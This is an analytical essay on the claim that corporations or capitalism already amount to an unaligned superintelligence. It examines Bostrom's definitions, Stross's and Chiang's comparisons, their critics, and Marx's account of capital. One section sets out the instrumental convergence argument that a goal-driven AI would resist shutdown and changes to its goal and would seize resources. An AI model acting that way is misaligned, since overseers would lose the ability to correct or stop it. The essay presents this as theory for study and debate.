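# The claim that capitalism is already an unaligned superintelligence

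## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The word usually refers to a future computer system, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety worry that such a system could be misaligned, meaning that its goal could differ from what the people it affects want or need. Various writers claim that something like this already exists. They argue that corporations, markets, or capitalism as a whole behave like a superhuman machine whose goal, usually profit, differs from ours.

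Left critics of capitalism have made a version of the claim, and the philosopher Nick Land reached another from very different politics. Two science-fiction writers have made similar comparisons. Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk excerpted at timboucher.ca, and Ted Chiang wrote, in an essay discussed in the forum thread *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Because completely artificial intelligence is hard to build, the forum post *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI") proposes an AI that uses people as components and hands parts of each task to different workers. It then says that readers probably already belong to one, because a corporation fits the description.

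As an argument, the claim runs as follows:

1. The system pursues an objective.
2. It does so with more than human ability.
3. The objective departs from human good.
4. Therefore the system is a misaligned superintelligence.

Claim (4) follows only if the ability in (2) is general. A pocket calculator exceeds human ability at arithmetic, but that does not make it a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied most of the definitions in this debate, did not count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence because it was smart only within one narrow domain (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003). The word "it" also has to refer to the same thing throughout the argument, and often it does not.

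### Firm, market, capitalism

"It" can mean a single corporation, a market, or capitalism as a whole, and a premise that is true of one may be false of another:

- A corporation has directors who can adopt a plan and drop it, which makes an objective easy to credit, but a single corporation may be too slow and too ignorant to exceed human ability in general.
- A market draws on the knowledge of far more people than any firm employs, which helps the premise about ability, but nobody in it sets a target for the whole, which leaves the premise about an objective in doubt.
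- Capitalism as a whole is where critics find the gravest departures from human good, but if courts, elections and welfare states count as parts of it, then it also contains much of what corrects those departures, and a charge that sticks to one industry may not stick to the system.

A writer who takes the objective from the firm, the ability from the market and the harm from capitalism has not shown that any one thing has all three. Some versions avoid this problem by keeping to one level, such as capitalism as a whole. In the discussion *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, a contributor says that even people who are keen on capitalism tend not to think it is aligned with human value generally, and that one possible conclusion is that we already live with "a misaligned superhuman optimizer". The contributor cautions that capitalism so far consists of humans and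 could turn much worse if AI replaced them, because the system would then have no reason to pay to keep people fed. The contributor also cautions that the conclusion does not imply that any other economic system would be better aligned.

### Optimizers and agents

Premise (1) has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the system is an optimizer, a process that steers the world towards outcomes that score high on some measure (its objective), whether or not anyone in it intends this. Natural selection, for example, produces eyes and wings although nothing in it plans them. On the strong reading, the system is an agent, which perceives its surroundings, chooses among actions and acts to achieve its aims. People are agents, and corporations might be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agency to suggest that fully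 automated corporations may possess "representational and motivational states" (roughly, beliefs and aims) distinct from those of the AI agents inside them.

It is much harder to point to anything in a market that perceives or chooses, so a claim about markets is safer on the weak reading. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that it has no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires, and he suggests the more neutral term "optimization process" for such a system. But he also warns against reading motives into things that have none, as when people say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think or that a car didn't want to start. "The market wanted lower wages" may be a remark of that sort, or it may be shorthand for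 a real tendency that an economist could measure.

### What counts as superintelligence

Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence have changed in ways that matter for premise (2). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defined it as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all fields, and counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creative work in science. The intellect could take any physical form, such as a digital computer or a network of computers. However, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they perform tasks no individual can, but wrote that they "are not intellects" and that in many fields they do worse than one human brain. You can't, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In 2003 he excluded such bodies again, arguing that they lack the integration an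 intellect needs.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is friendlier to groups. Its chapter *Forms of Superintelligence* separates three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A simulated brain running at ten thousand times the biological speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
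- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a margin at least as large as the one between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Bostrom counts firms, countries and humanity as a whole as collective intelligences. They do well on problems that people can split up and check piece by piece, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger franchise, but he puts every present-day group a very long way below collective superintelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory site, follows him. It describes corporations as closest to the collective form of superintelligence, but without the quality form or the speed form, since no number of programmers will write an operating system in one minute.

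The collective definition excludes capitalism for an odd reason. It requires performance far above any current cognitive system, and the world economy is itself a current system, perhaps the largest, so it cannot far outperform itself. Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century and adds that, from a Pleistocene starting point, when the world held at most a thousandth of its present population, one could regard today's humanity as approaching superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking on the podcast Clearer Thinking, doubts that any standard definition exists. His own bar is an AI better at every cognitive task than any human, "likely every human combined". Capitalism would struggle to meet that bar too, because it is made up of more or less all of those humans.

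A defender of the claim can choose a lower standard, the best single human mind. This is the comparison in the general definition from Bostrom's own book, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* while noting that Bostrom concedes it is vague. What is being measured matters as much as the standard. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), some accounts of advanced AI ascribe intelligence only to individuals, whereas Bostrom's also includes collectives. So part of the dispute over premise (2) is about what to compare with what, which evidence about corporations cannot settle.

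In 2003 Bostrom excluded corporations from superintelligence because they weren't integrated enough, but by 2014 he treated integration as a matter of degree. He imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Bostrom counts that civilization as a superintelligence even though its members cooperate only loosely. Tighter integration might eventually turn such a collective into a single mind. Markets are loosely integrated and firms somewhat more tightly, but loose integration alone no longer excludes either.

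### Misalignment and the paperclip maximizer

Premise (3) is meant to establish that the system's objective is the wrong one, which is a more exact claim than a moral complaint. The objective can be wrong without malice and, if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, without any lack of intelligence. His 2012 paper argues that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal however intelligent it is, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. If so, growth in the ability of a firm or an economy is no reason to expect its objective to improve. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a group in this condition that critics of capitalism would recognize. It is a large, superbly coordinated body of knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglect the risks to their own survival, so that a short burst of growth ends in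 total collapse.

Deciding what an objective should align with is a separate difficulty. The essay *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* treats AI alignment as a special case of a larger problem in the structure of capitalism. AI alignment is hard partly because no leading ethical theory captures all our moral intuitions, so nobody can write down human values in full. Anyone who defends premise (3) faces the same problem, because showing that an objective departs from human good requires an account of human good, and people disagree about what that is.

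The paperclip maximizer, the standard example of misalignment, also appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper. He first describes a superintelligence whose sole goal is something arbitrary, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later he explains that such a machine might arise if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The name now refers to any imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because it has no other objective. The popular form of the claim replaces the machine with capitalism and paperclips with profit.

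Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why a paperclip machine would resist being shut down or changed. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to adopt the same intermediate ones. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can, in many scenarios, do more for that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It can also do more if it still has the same goal later, so it has a reason to block changes to the goal. It has a reason to acquire resources too, because they help with almost any goal. In these respects, a machine that counted grains of sand would behave much like one that made paperclips.

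Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, finds none of this plausible. He asks why a machine able to override its programming would keep a fixed goal, and says that in an evolving world fixed goals would be almost fatal to any life-form. Bostrom, however, argues in his 2003 paper that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal, and by that standard the change is nearly always a loss. He limits this argument to systems with "a clearly identified top goal", which he doubts humans have. It is unclear whether corporations have one.

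The choice between the two readings of premise (1) matters here. In Bostrom's account, an agent recognizes its reasons for surviving and gathering resources, and does so more reliably the more intelligent it is. A mere optimizer doesn't recognize reasons, though similar behaviour could still emerge if firms that neglect survival and resources go under while the others remain. That is a different argument and needs its own evidence. A writer who defends only the weak reading of premise (1) therefore cannot rely on Bostrom's account to show that capitalism would behave like the paperclip machine.

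### What people conclude

Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI alignment, has noticed that people who accept the comparison draw at least three conclusions from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that corporations threaten human values as a misaligned AI would, and that governments should control them much more tightly or abolish them. Others point out that corporations have helped greatly increase wealth and well-being with fairly minor side effects, and see no reason to worry about AI if this is what misaligned superintelligences do. Still others think societies have controlled corporations well enough to benefit from them, and hope to learn from this how to control AI. Miles sets aside the dispute between the first two groups and addresses the third.

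The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers is one of the milder restrainers. He calls corporate entities "the AIs we have created" and wants a revised social contract under which they share responsibility for maintaining society. Restraint does not depend on the comparison, however, and one can support it while thinking the numbered argument is muddled. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues for making companies pay the environmental costs of AI, taxing profits adequately, enforcing antitrust law strongly and giving companies duties to more than the majority shareholders. It presents these measures as remedies for problems of capitalism that AI is making worse.

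People who are unworried must also assume that a future AI would be no more capable than today's corporations and no harder to keep in check, which the numbered argument does not claim. The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations already count as intelligent, since economists model them as having preferences and they have a lot of power to optimize. Luke Muehlhauser, who discussed the idea with the post's writer, objected that organizations are less versatile than humans. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is more cheerful. It calls corporations "sociopaths" that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good.

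Land thinks people should let the process run, a conclusion missing from Miles's list. He does not accept human good as the standard that should govern the process. Effective accelerationists, whose online movement began in 2022, also want markets and AI to advance without restraint.

Sceptics think the comparison fails, and Bostrom's verdicts of 1998 and 2003 make him an early one. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues in more detail that corporations, because they consist of humans, share most of the abilities that make humans formidable agents, including strategic awareness and the capacity to deceive. For the same reason, a human could generally foresee a corporation's moves, but might not be able to foresee a superintelligence's. Replies to the forum post *What’s the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* add that states and corporations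 need people and so have no incentive to get rid of them, that quarrelling factions divide them from within, and that rivals hold them in check. A sceptic of this kind may still agree with everything the restrainers say about corporations.

The camps part on these questions:

- Do firms pursue profit as a goal, or only behave now and then as if they did?
- Does a market, or capitalism as a whole, pursue anything?
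- At which tasks do firms and markets exceed the best individual people, and by how much?
- How far does the pursuit of profit depart from the public good, and how well do law, competition and politics correct it?
- Does the record of corporations, which need people, reveal anything about AI systems that might not?
- Would control methods that work on corporations work on something faster and more capable?
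- Is human good the right standard for judging the process at all?

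## The science-fiction writers' case that corporations are slow AIs

The idea that an organization is a machine made of people is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), put it forward in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He argued that when an organization uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are alive, because anything that does the work of a machine part is a machine part. He called bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" and warned that, like metal machines, they give the right answers only to people who ask the right questions.

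In *The UFAI among us*, Phil Goetz put the idea to an audience that already worried about AI. His conclusion is milder than the title suggests. He observed that corporations value loyalty, status, independence and power much as people do, although they differ from people in nearly every physical respect. He took this as a sign that competition pushes intelligent systems towards similar values whatever their hardware. Stross and Chiang drew darker conclusions in December 2017.

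### Why Stross calls a corporation an AI

*Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), a keynote given at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, begins by dismissing the kind of AI its audience probably had in mind. Stross sees little sign that human-like, self-directed machines are coming, and he calls transhumanism, the movement that hopes for them, "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He says engineers are instead building self-optimizing tools that resemble our intelligence about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

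He then dates the arrival of AI to between 1553 and 1844. In the later year, the British Joint Stock Companies Act let any legal person register a company for a fee. Before that, founding one required a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

Stross gives several reasons for calling a company an AI. He cites the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd, who defined a corporation as many individuals united into one body that outlives its members and can own property, make contracts and go to court like a person. Stross asked his listeners whether that sounded like a piece of software. Corporations also have goals and act on them. They have a life cycle, which is getting shorter. A typical company on the S&P 500 index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts fewer than 20, largely, he thinks, because corporations take one another over. Corporations replace their staff much as a body replaces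 its cells, and they can dispense with even a chief executive who damages them, as had recently happened to the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

The comparison between corporations and AIs depends mostly on the claim that a corporation has goals of its own, which persist even when everyone inside it is replaced. Some other items on this list support the comparison less. Legal personhood has no bearing on intelligence, since the law also grants it to shell companies with no employees. Outliving one's members isn't specific to corporations either, since churches and universities do it too.

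When a listener asked whether he meant the comparison literally or figuratively, Stross answered "Almost literally". He explained it using the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese, so well that people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle's point was that running a program is not the same as understanding. Stross used the example to argue that a corporation is a box with people in it that takes inputs and produces outputs, and that it matters little whether software does the work or humans do it by following rules. He granted that one has to look at a company "at a very abstract level" to see it this way.

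But Searle's clerk doesn't understand the messages, whereas a firm's engineers and lawyers understand much of what they are doing, and the firm would stop working if they didn't. A corporation therefore looks more like a way of combining human minds than a program running on people. This counts against the claim that the comparison is "almost literally" true, but not against the weaker claim that corporations are optimizers, since an optimizer doesn't need to understand anything.

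Stross seems to have moved some way towards the weaker claim. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a talk at the University of Edinburgh's *IT Futures* conference, he used the aircraft maker Boeing as his example. A Boeing 787 has around six million parts, and designing one is far beyond any single engineer, but the company found a way to design, test, build and maintain it that doesn't depend on any one person. Stross argues that Boeing has no mind "as such" but functions as an improvised, rules-based AI with drives like those of a living thing. It takes in money and materials, produces goods and a surplus that pays for more inputs, and becomes more efficient when it replaces fragile human components with automated ones.

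### What the corporation maximizes

In Leipzig, Stross applied Elon Musk's fear of the paperclip maximizer to Musk's own companies. He described Tesla as a maximizer of batteries, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats, SpaceX as a maximizer of payload put into orbit, and SolarCity as a maximizer of solar panels. He argued that all three are designed to maximize returns to shareholders, even if this cooks the planet the shareholders live on. In his account, every corporation, whether it sells beer or life insurance, has an implicit goal of generating revenue, because one that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a larger one. Revenue is an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, since a firm needs it to pursue any other goal, as a mammal needs to breathe.

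Stross's comparison of making money to breathing weakens his argument. Mammals have to breathe, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible, and a firm that needs revenue to survive has no obvious reason to maximize it either. The paperclip machine is dangerous because its goal has no upper limit. To get from "firms must make money" to "firms make as much money as they can", Stross would have to show that competition eliminates firms that settle for less. The shrinking lifespan of S&P 500 companies shows that large firms disappear faster than they used to, but not that they disappear because they settled for less.

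He also treats revenue, profit and shareholder return as one objective, although they can conflict. Uber, which he mentions later, subsidized its drivers to push competing taxi firms out of business, gaining revenue at the expense of profit. He is more convincing in his summary, where he argues that existing AIs, unlike the naive picture of a paperclip maximizer, have several agendas at once, pursuing profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge as well as their overt goal.

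Stross's longest example is the car industry. Mass motoring needs petrol stations and pipelines, which need access to land with oil under it. He blames this chain of needs for a permanent occupation force in Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. Cars also bring jaywalking laws and sprawling suburbs, which hurt buses and trams. Companies lobby for conditions like these, and politicians sometimes have personal reasons to help. Ernest Marples, the British transport minister behind the rail reforms of the 1960s, made a fortune from shares in a motorway builder. The reforms closed many branch lines while road-building surged.

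Stross admits that the car industry alone is not a pure paperclip maximizer, but he thinks that together with oil, road-building and accident insurance it forms a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem" that kills about one and a quarter million people a year on the roads. Unlike a corporation, this group of industries has no directors who could have adopted an objective for it. The industries' interests also partly conflict (insurers would rather pay for fewer crashes), and Stross doesn't explain how they share a goal. The death toll alone doesn't measure misalignment either, because people also want what cars give them. Stross acknowledges that modern cars are fast, efficient and comfortable, and he credits the law for this, since seat belts were not standard in the 1950s and brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s.

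In Stross's account, regulators are society's main defence against paperclip maximizers, but they can fail in two ways. Industries can capture them, because the people who understand a complicated technology mostly come from the companies that make it. His example is Ajit Pai, then head of the US Federal Communications Commission, who had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. Regulators can also act too slowly. The European Union's rule on website cookies appeared in 2011, when companies already had other ways of tracking people, and the European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until the company's eighth year.

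A critic of lobbying could make both points without mentioning AI, but Stross uses the comparison to draw a further conclusion. If the law struggles against organizations that move slowly, he argues, it will do worse against software that changes too fast for courts and legislatures to follow.

### What corporate history predicts for software

Stross had imagined one ending to this story much earlier, in his novel *Accelerando* (2005). Its dangerous machines, known as the Vile Offspring, are descendants of automated trading systems. They have no interest in making war on people, but they are so much better at economics that humanity has to leave the inner solar system.

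The 2017 talk predicts something closer to home. In 1995, Stross says, the builders of the web made a terrible decision, which was to fund it through advertising. Advertising already was a slow AI that tried to maximize its hold on human attention. Attention is scarce (a week has only 168 hours), so the industry had to learn who each person is and what will hold their eye, and threats and outrages do so at least as well as pleasant things. Software built for this business takes over its objective. Stross gives four examples of what he expects to follow:

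- Political campaigns and foreign governments will use people's social-media connections to aim propaganda at the voters most open to it.
- Neural networks will produce fake video, so that by 2027 nobody will be able to trust footage without a cryptographic signature tracing it back to a camera.
- Apps will learn how to be addictive, perhaps by reading the user's face through the phone's camera and adjusting what they show.
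- Somebody will combine location data, social-media profiles and the techniques of mobile games into an app that rewards its players for attacking whoever the developer hates.

He adds that the developer of the last app could be a paperclip maximizer doing what it does, "and you are the paper". It needn't be an extremist or a hostile state.

Convincing generated video arrived within the decade, as Stross forecast. But these forecasts are about what people and firms will do with software, and the software doesn't form its own aims in any of them. Stross concludes from corporate history that a machine inherits the objective of the business that builds it, and one could believe this without believing that the business is itself an AI. He told his audience that he didn't know how to regulate the new technologies, though he wanted oversight of the algorithms that choose what Facebook shows people,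 and he thought a bleak future was avoidable.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner for digital rights, accepted the comparison but thought Stross had mistaken the cause in his history of the web. Writing for Boing Boing (2017), he described corporations as slow AIs that show what happens when people build "machines" to optimize for one kind of growth above every moral consideration. He argued that the web grew up just as the United States was dismantling its Depression-era financial rules, so the technology industry was the first to try treating corporate growth as the greatest virtue. If readers had paid a tiny sum for each page, he argued, the same firms would have optimized for grabbing those sums instead of attention. He added that people on the early web could fight back with pop-up blockers, but Google and Facebook had since become powerful enough to use the law against tools that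 give users more control.

Stross included Doctorow's argument in his published text and called it entirely right, but added that this was a chicken-and-egg problem, because a commercial web could not have existed without deregulated finance. The two differ on where a corporation's objective comes from. Stross derives it from the need to survive, which would apply to firms under almost any rules. Doctorow calls the supposed legal duty to put profit above everything else a lie, and he traces its influence to political decisions of the 1980s and 1990s. If Doctorow is right, voters and legislators could change the objective.

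### Chiang's strawberry fields

Chiang's (2017) BuzzFeed essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from another of Musk's examples. An AI told to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually destroys civilization to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang suggests that so many technologists find this plausible because they are used to technology companies behaving this way. He argues that the strawberry machine does what every start-up would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

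Chiang supports the comparison between corporations and AI with examples of corporate conduct he considers typical. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also argues that both lack outside control. People who fear AI assume that nobody will be able to switch it off, and technology workers had for two decades taken for granted that governments have no authority over the internet.

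The essay's most original point is that corporations lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognize one's own condition, as when a person with a mental illness knows that they are ill. Chiang used to find it odd that imaginary AIs could solve problems beyond any human and yet could not do what almost every adult has done, which is to step back and ask whether their current course of action is a good idea. Then he realized that corporations are already machines without insight. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and erodes it by pushing them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides.

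This describes corporations better than it describes the strawberry machine. Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's best interests, including its own. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine whose only final goal is strawberries could understand that people hate the result and go on planting. His corporations fit this possibility better than he notices, since they are full of people who see the harm and carry on. His example therefore supports the idea that knowing human values needn't lead to acting on them, which is one of the main things that people who fear AI are trying to explain.

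Chiang argues that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligent AI will stop at nothing because that is how they themselves behaved, and so Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Doctorow makes the same charge about "captains of industry", and Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* (2017) carried a headline calling Musk's fear of runaway AI a projection of his terror of runaway corporations. Chiang thinks the fear is sincere. He considers but drops the more cynical theory that technology firms spread it as a distraction, and points out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had the most to gain from a distraction, was complacent about AI.

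Chiang also argues that technologists have their priorities wrong. He finds it ironic that people propose to make AI "friendly", meaning aligned with human goals, when society has failed to teach corporations ethics and did nothing to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He suspects that designing a friendly AI is simply more fun to think about than regulating an industry. Yet he closes by asking companies to recognize the consequences of their behaviour and rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it completely. This request is hard to reconcile with his own account of why they lack insight. If capitalism punishes executives who show insight, then appealing to their conscience will mostly get those who respond replaced.

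### What a resemblance can prove

*Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*, a post by an economist on the blog Digitopoly, calls Chiang's essay an incoherent mess. Chiang had claimed that Google, Facebook and Amazon are "profoundly anticompetitive" but escape antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. The economist replied that they surely meet the traditional criteria for monopoly in some markets, and that this attracts considerable scrutiny, which restrains them. The economist also considered Chiang's remark that it is almost impossible to run a business online without Google plain wrong, since Amazon, Facebook and many others do so.

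The two also disagree about why Facebook had no paid version without advertisements. Chiang took this as proof that showing advertisements is the company's real goal. The economist argued that few users would pay more than the advertisements earn, and concluded that Facebook was a firm that had found a balance rather than a machine obsessed with advertisements. Both explanations fit the facts of 2017, and both are compatible with a firm that seeks profit. Meta, Facebook's parent company, started selling an ad-free subscription in the European Union in 2023, after regulators there had restricted its use of personal data, which suggests that the balance depends partly on the law.

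The economist also complains that readers never find out whether Chiang thinks AI is a problem. This is unfair, since Chiang says that the fears are probably genuine but that this doesn't mean "they reflect a real threat", and that the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero doesn't make him worry about a superintelligence waking up. The better objection is that he gives little argument for this view.

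Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk, attacked that weakness in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), though he accepted the comparison itself. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and a future superintelligence would be another non-human optimizer. Such systems can "know" what people value without acting on it. People at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge.

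He rejects the inference from this likeness to the conclusion that the fear of AI is absurd. Suppose someone listed the ways a fusion power plant would resemble a star, announced that stars are the real fusion power plants, and inferred that nobody will ever build one. The resemblance is real and comes from a shared mechanism, but it gives no reason to doubt that a plant could be built, and if anything it shows that the mechanism works.

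Alexander treats the charge of projection separately. As a psychiatrist, he avoids diagnosing it in patients he doesn't know well, because it makes a real complaint easy to dismiss. If a woman says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she hates them herself, when in fact the husband is abusing them. The method can also explain away anything. One could dismiss black holes, which suck in everything around them, as a projection of the way Einstein's fame drew money from the humanities to physics. Alexander adds that the history is wrong, since the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later. His objection to projection as an argument about AI seems decisive, because even if Musk does fear a machine in his own image, the origin of his fear doesn't settle whether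 the machine is possible.

The objection also applies in part to Stross. Commenters pointed out that he used the history of corporations to forecast what software would do, not to show that fears of AI were foolish, so the fusion example doesn't apply to most of his talk. But his dismissal of self-improving AI is also an argument from resemblance, since it rests largely on the claim that belief in such AI looks like a religion and therefore probably is one.

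A commenter called komponisto defended Chiang, replying that Alexander had mistaken the essay's subject. On this reading, Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. The essay would then support complacency about AI only if one assumed that capitalism is harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another commenter added that the two dangers are connected, because the most likely builders of a powerful AI are companies that care about money before nearly everything else.

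The defence holds for the better half of the essay but not all of it, because Chiang does say that the fear of superintelligence reflects the people who hold it and not a real threat, and Alexander's fusion example is a fair answer to that. Chiang argues the point directly only in brief. He says that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero aren't useful for tasks in the physical world, and that a robot able to cook scrambled eggs in someone's kitchen is still a long way off. This affects how soon a dangerous machine might arrive, but not whether one could. He also says that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems. Alexander's readers replied that if a superintelligence could take any form, we have no reason to expect most forms to be safe. Even the mathematician might want our atoms to build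 a larger brain and prove better theorems, which is an example of the instrumental convergence thesis.

In the same discussion, a commenter called Nornagest raised an objection that applies to all three writers. He wrote that Stross's idea had seemed insightful until he thought about how much motivated reasoning it takes to single out corporations. Wiener had listed armies and bureaus alongside them, and Alexander's optimizers include electoral politics. Stross has a partial answer, since he thinks that governments have come to imitate corporations. But the other features he cites, interchangeable staff and a drive to survive and expand, describe a ministry or a church about as well. A case against capitalism in particular has to rely on what is peculiar to firms, such as their owners' claim on the profits and the threat of bankruptcy.

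### The writers' later views

Chiang has since made the argument about AI that his critics found missing in 2017. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the assumptions behind an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, and found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked. He told Klein, in a passage quoted in *Ted Chiang*, that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same holds for most technologies, because people dread how capitalism will use them. This claim is more careful than the charge of projection, since it covers ordinary workers as well as billionaires and places the danger in how the machine is used.

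Chiang kept to this view as chatbots spread. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, discussed in the blog post *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), he compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which gives managers cover for decisions they already want to make. He wrote that the disaster to fear is corporations using AI to wreck the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholders. He told Perrigo in a TIME profile that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is a good idea for a story, but that it is jarring to hear people discuss it as something that will happen. In a conversation that e-flux (2024) published, he repeated a saying he had used in 2017, that people find it easier to picture the end of the world than the end of capitalism, and added Ursula Le Guin's reminder that the divine right of kings once seemed inescapable too.

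Stross has likewise focused more on the misuse of AI than on its rebellion. In his Edinburgh talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, he said the real threat was opaque systems that encode our prejudices and whose decisions people can't appeal. In remarks reported by The Space Review, he worried less that AI would enslave people than that others would use it to take away their agency, and he mentioned that joint stock corporations may already mimic an AI.

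Doctorow's recent subjects include monopoly and, according to the topics listed for an interview with the Tanner Humanities Center, AI as a boss's fantasy of a business without workers. By November 2023 Stross, too, was blaming particular people, complaining that technology billionaires had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and mistaken a dystopia for a plan. His Leipzig talk had described a chief executive as a cell that the corporation could replace, but in his 2023 account the billionaires are rich enough to bend reality to their wishes.

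## The left critics' case that capital acts as a subject

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx offered an explanation of why firms would seek as much money as possible and not just enough to survive, which Stross's talk lacks. Most left-wing writers who describe capital as something that acts build on this explanation, whether or not they mention AI.

### How £100 becomes £110

Marx begins with two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes, which Marx writes as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110, which Marx writes as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. M is the original £100 and ΔM is the extra £10, which Marx calls "surplus-value". The peasant trades to get clothes he wants, but the merchant has no use for cotton, and swapping £100 for £100 would be a pointless risk, so he can gain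 only by ending up with more money.

The peasant's wants limit his trading, because he can stop once he has the clothes. The merchant has no such stopping point, since his trading begins and ends with money. His £110 is a limited sum, just as his £100 was, and he has the same reason to increase it. Marx credits an early version of this distinction to Aristotle, who separated supplying a household, which needs only so many useful things, from making money, which has no limit. The paperclip maximizer's goal also has no limit.

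Marx is describing the owner's role as a capitalist. His account would be doubtful as a description of a whole person, since most people care less about their tenth million than their first. He says an owner functions as a capitalist only in so far as the pursuit of ever more wealth is the sole motive of his operations, and to that extent the owner is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The human being has the awareness and the will, but the aim comes from the circuit.

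Marx then drops the merchant and describes the same movement as that of value itself. Value takes the form of money, then cotton, then money again, preserving itself and growing along the way. In German, he calls value an *automatisches Subjekt*, an "automatic subject". In the philosophy Marx had studied, a subject is something that acts and remains itself through its changes. The first English translation leaves out the word "subject" and describes value as taking on an "automatically active character". Marx had already called capital "the active subject" in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58.

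Marx was partly mocking the idea. In the same chapter he writes that value has an "occult quality" of adding value to itself and lays golden eggs. He thought the increase came from workers, who produce more value than employers pay them in wages. Animate Assembly's *Capital*, an encyclopedia-style entry, calls the term enigmatic because labour supplies the growth that the term credits to capital. Most economists today reject Marx's theory that labour is the source of value. The point about limits doesn't depend on that theory, however, because it requires only that investors put money in to get more out.

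### Why owners can't simply stop

Nothing in the argument so far prevents the merchant from retiring on his £110. Later in the book, Marx argues that competition prevents it. Competition makes each owner feel the laws of capitalist production as "external coercive laws" and compels him to keep extending his capital to preserve it. He can extend it only through accumulation, the reinvestment of profit to make more profit.

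Suppose two firms each start with £100 and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything and has 100 × 1.1⁷, or about £195, after seven years. The other's owner spends the £10 profit each year, so the firm still has £100. He has spent £70 on himself and has suffered no harm so far.

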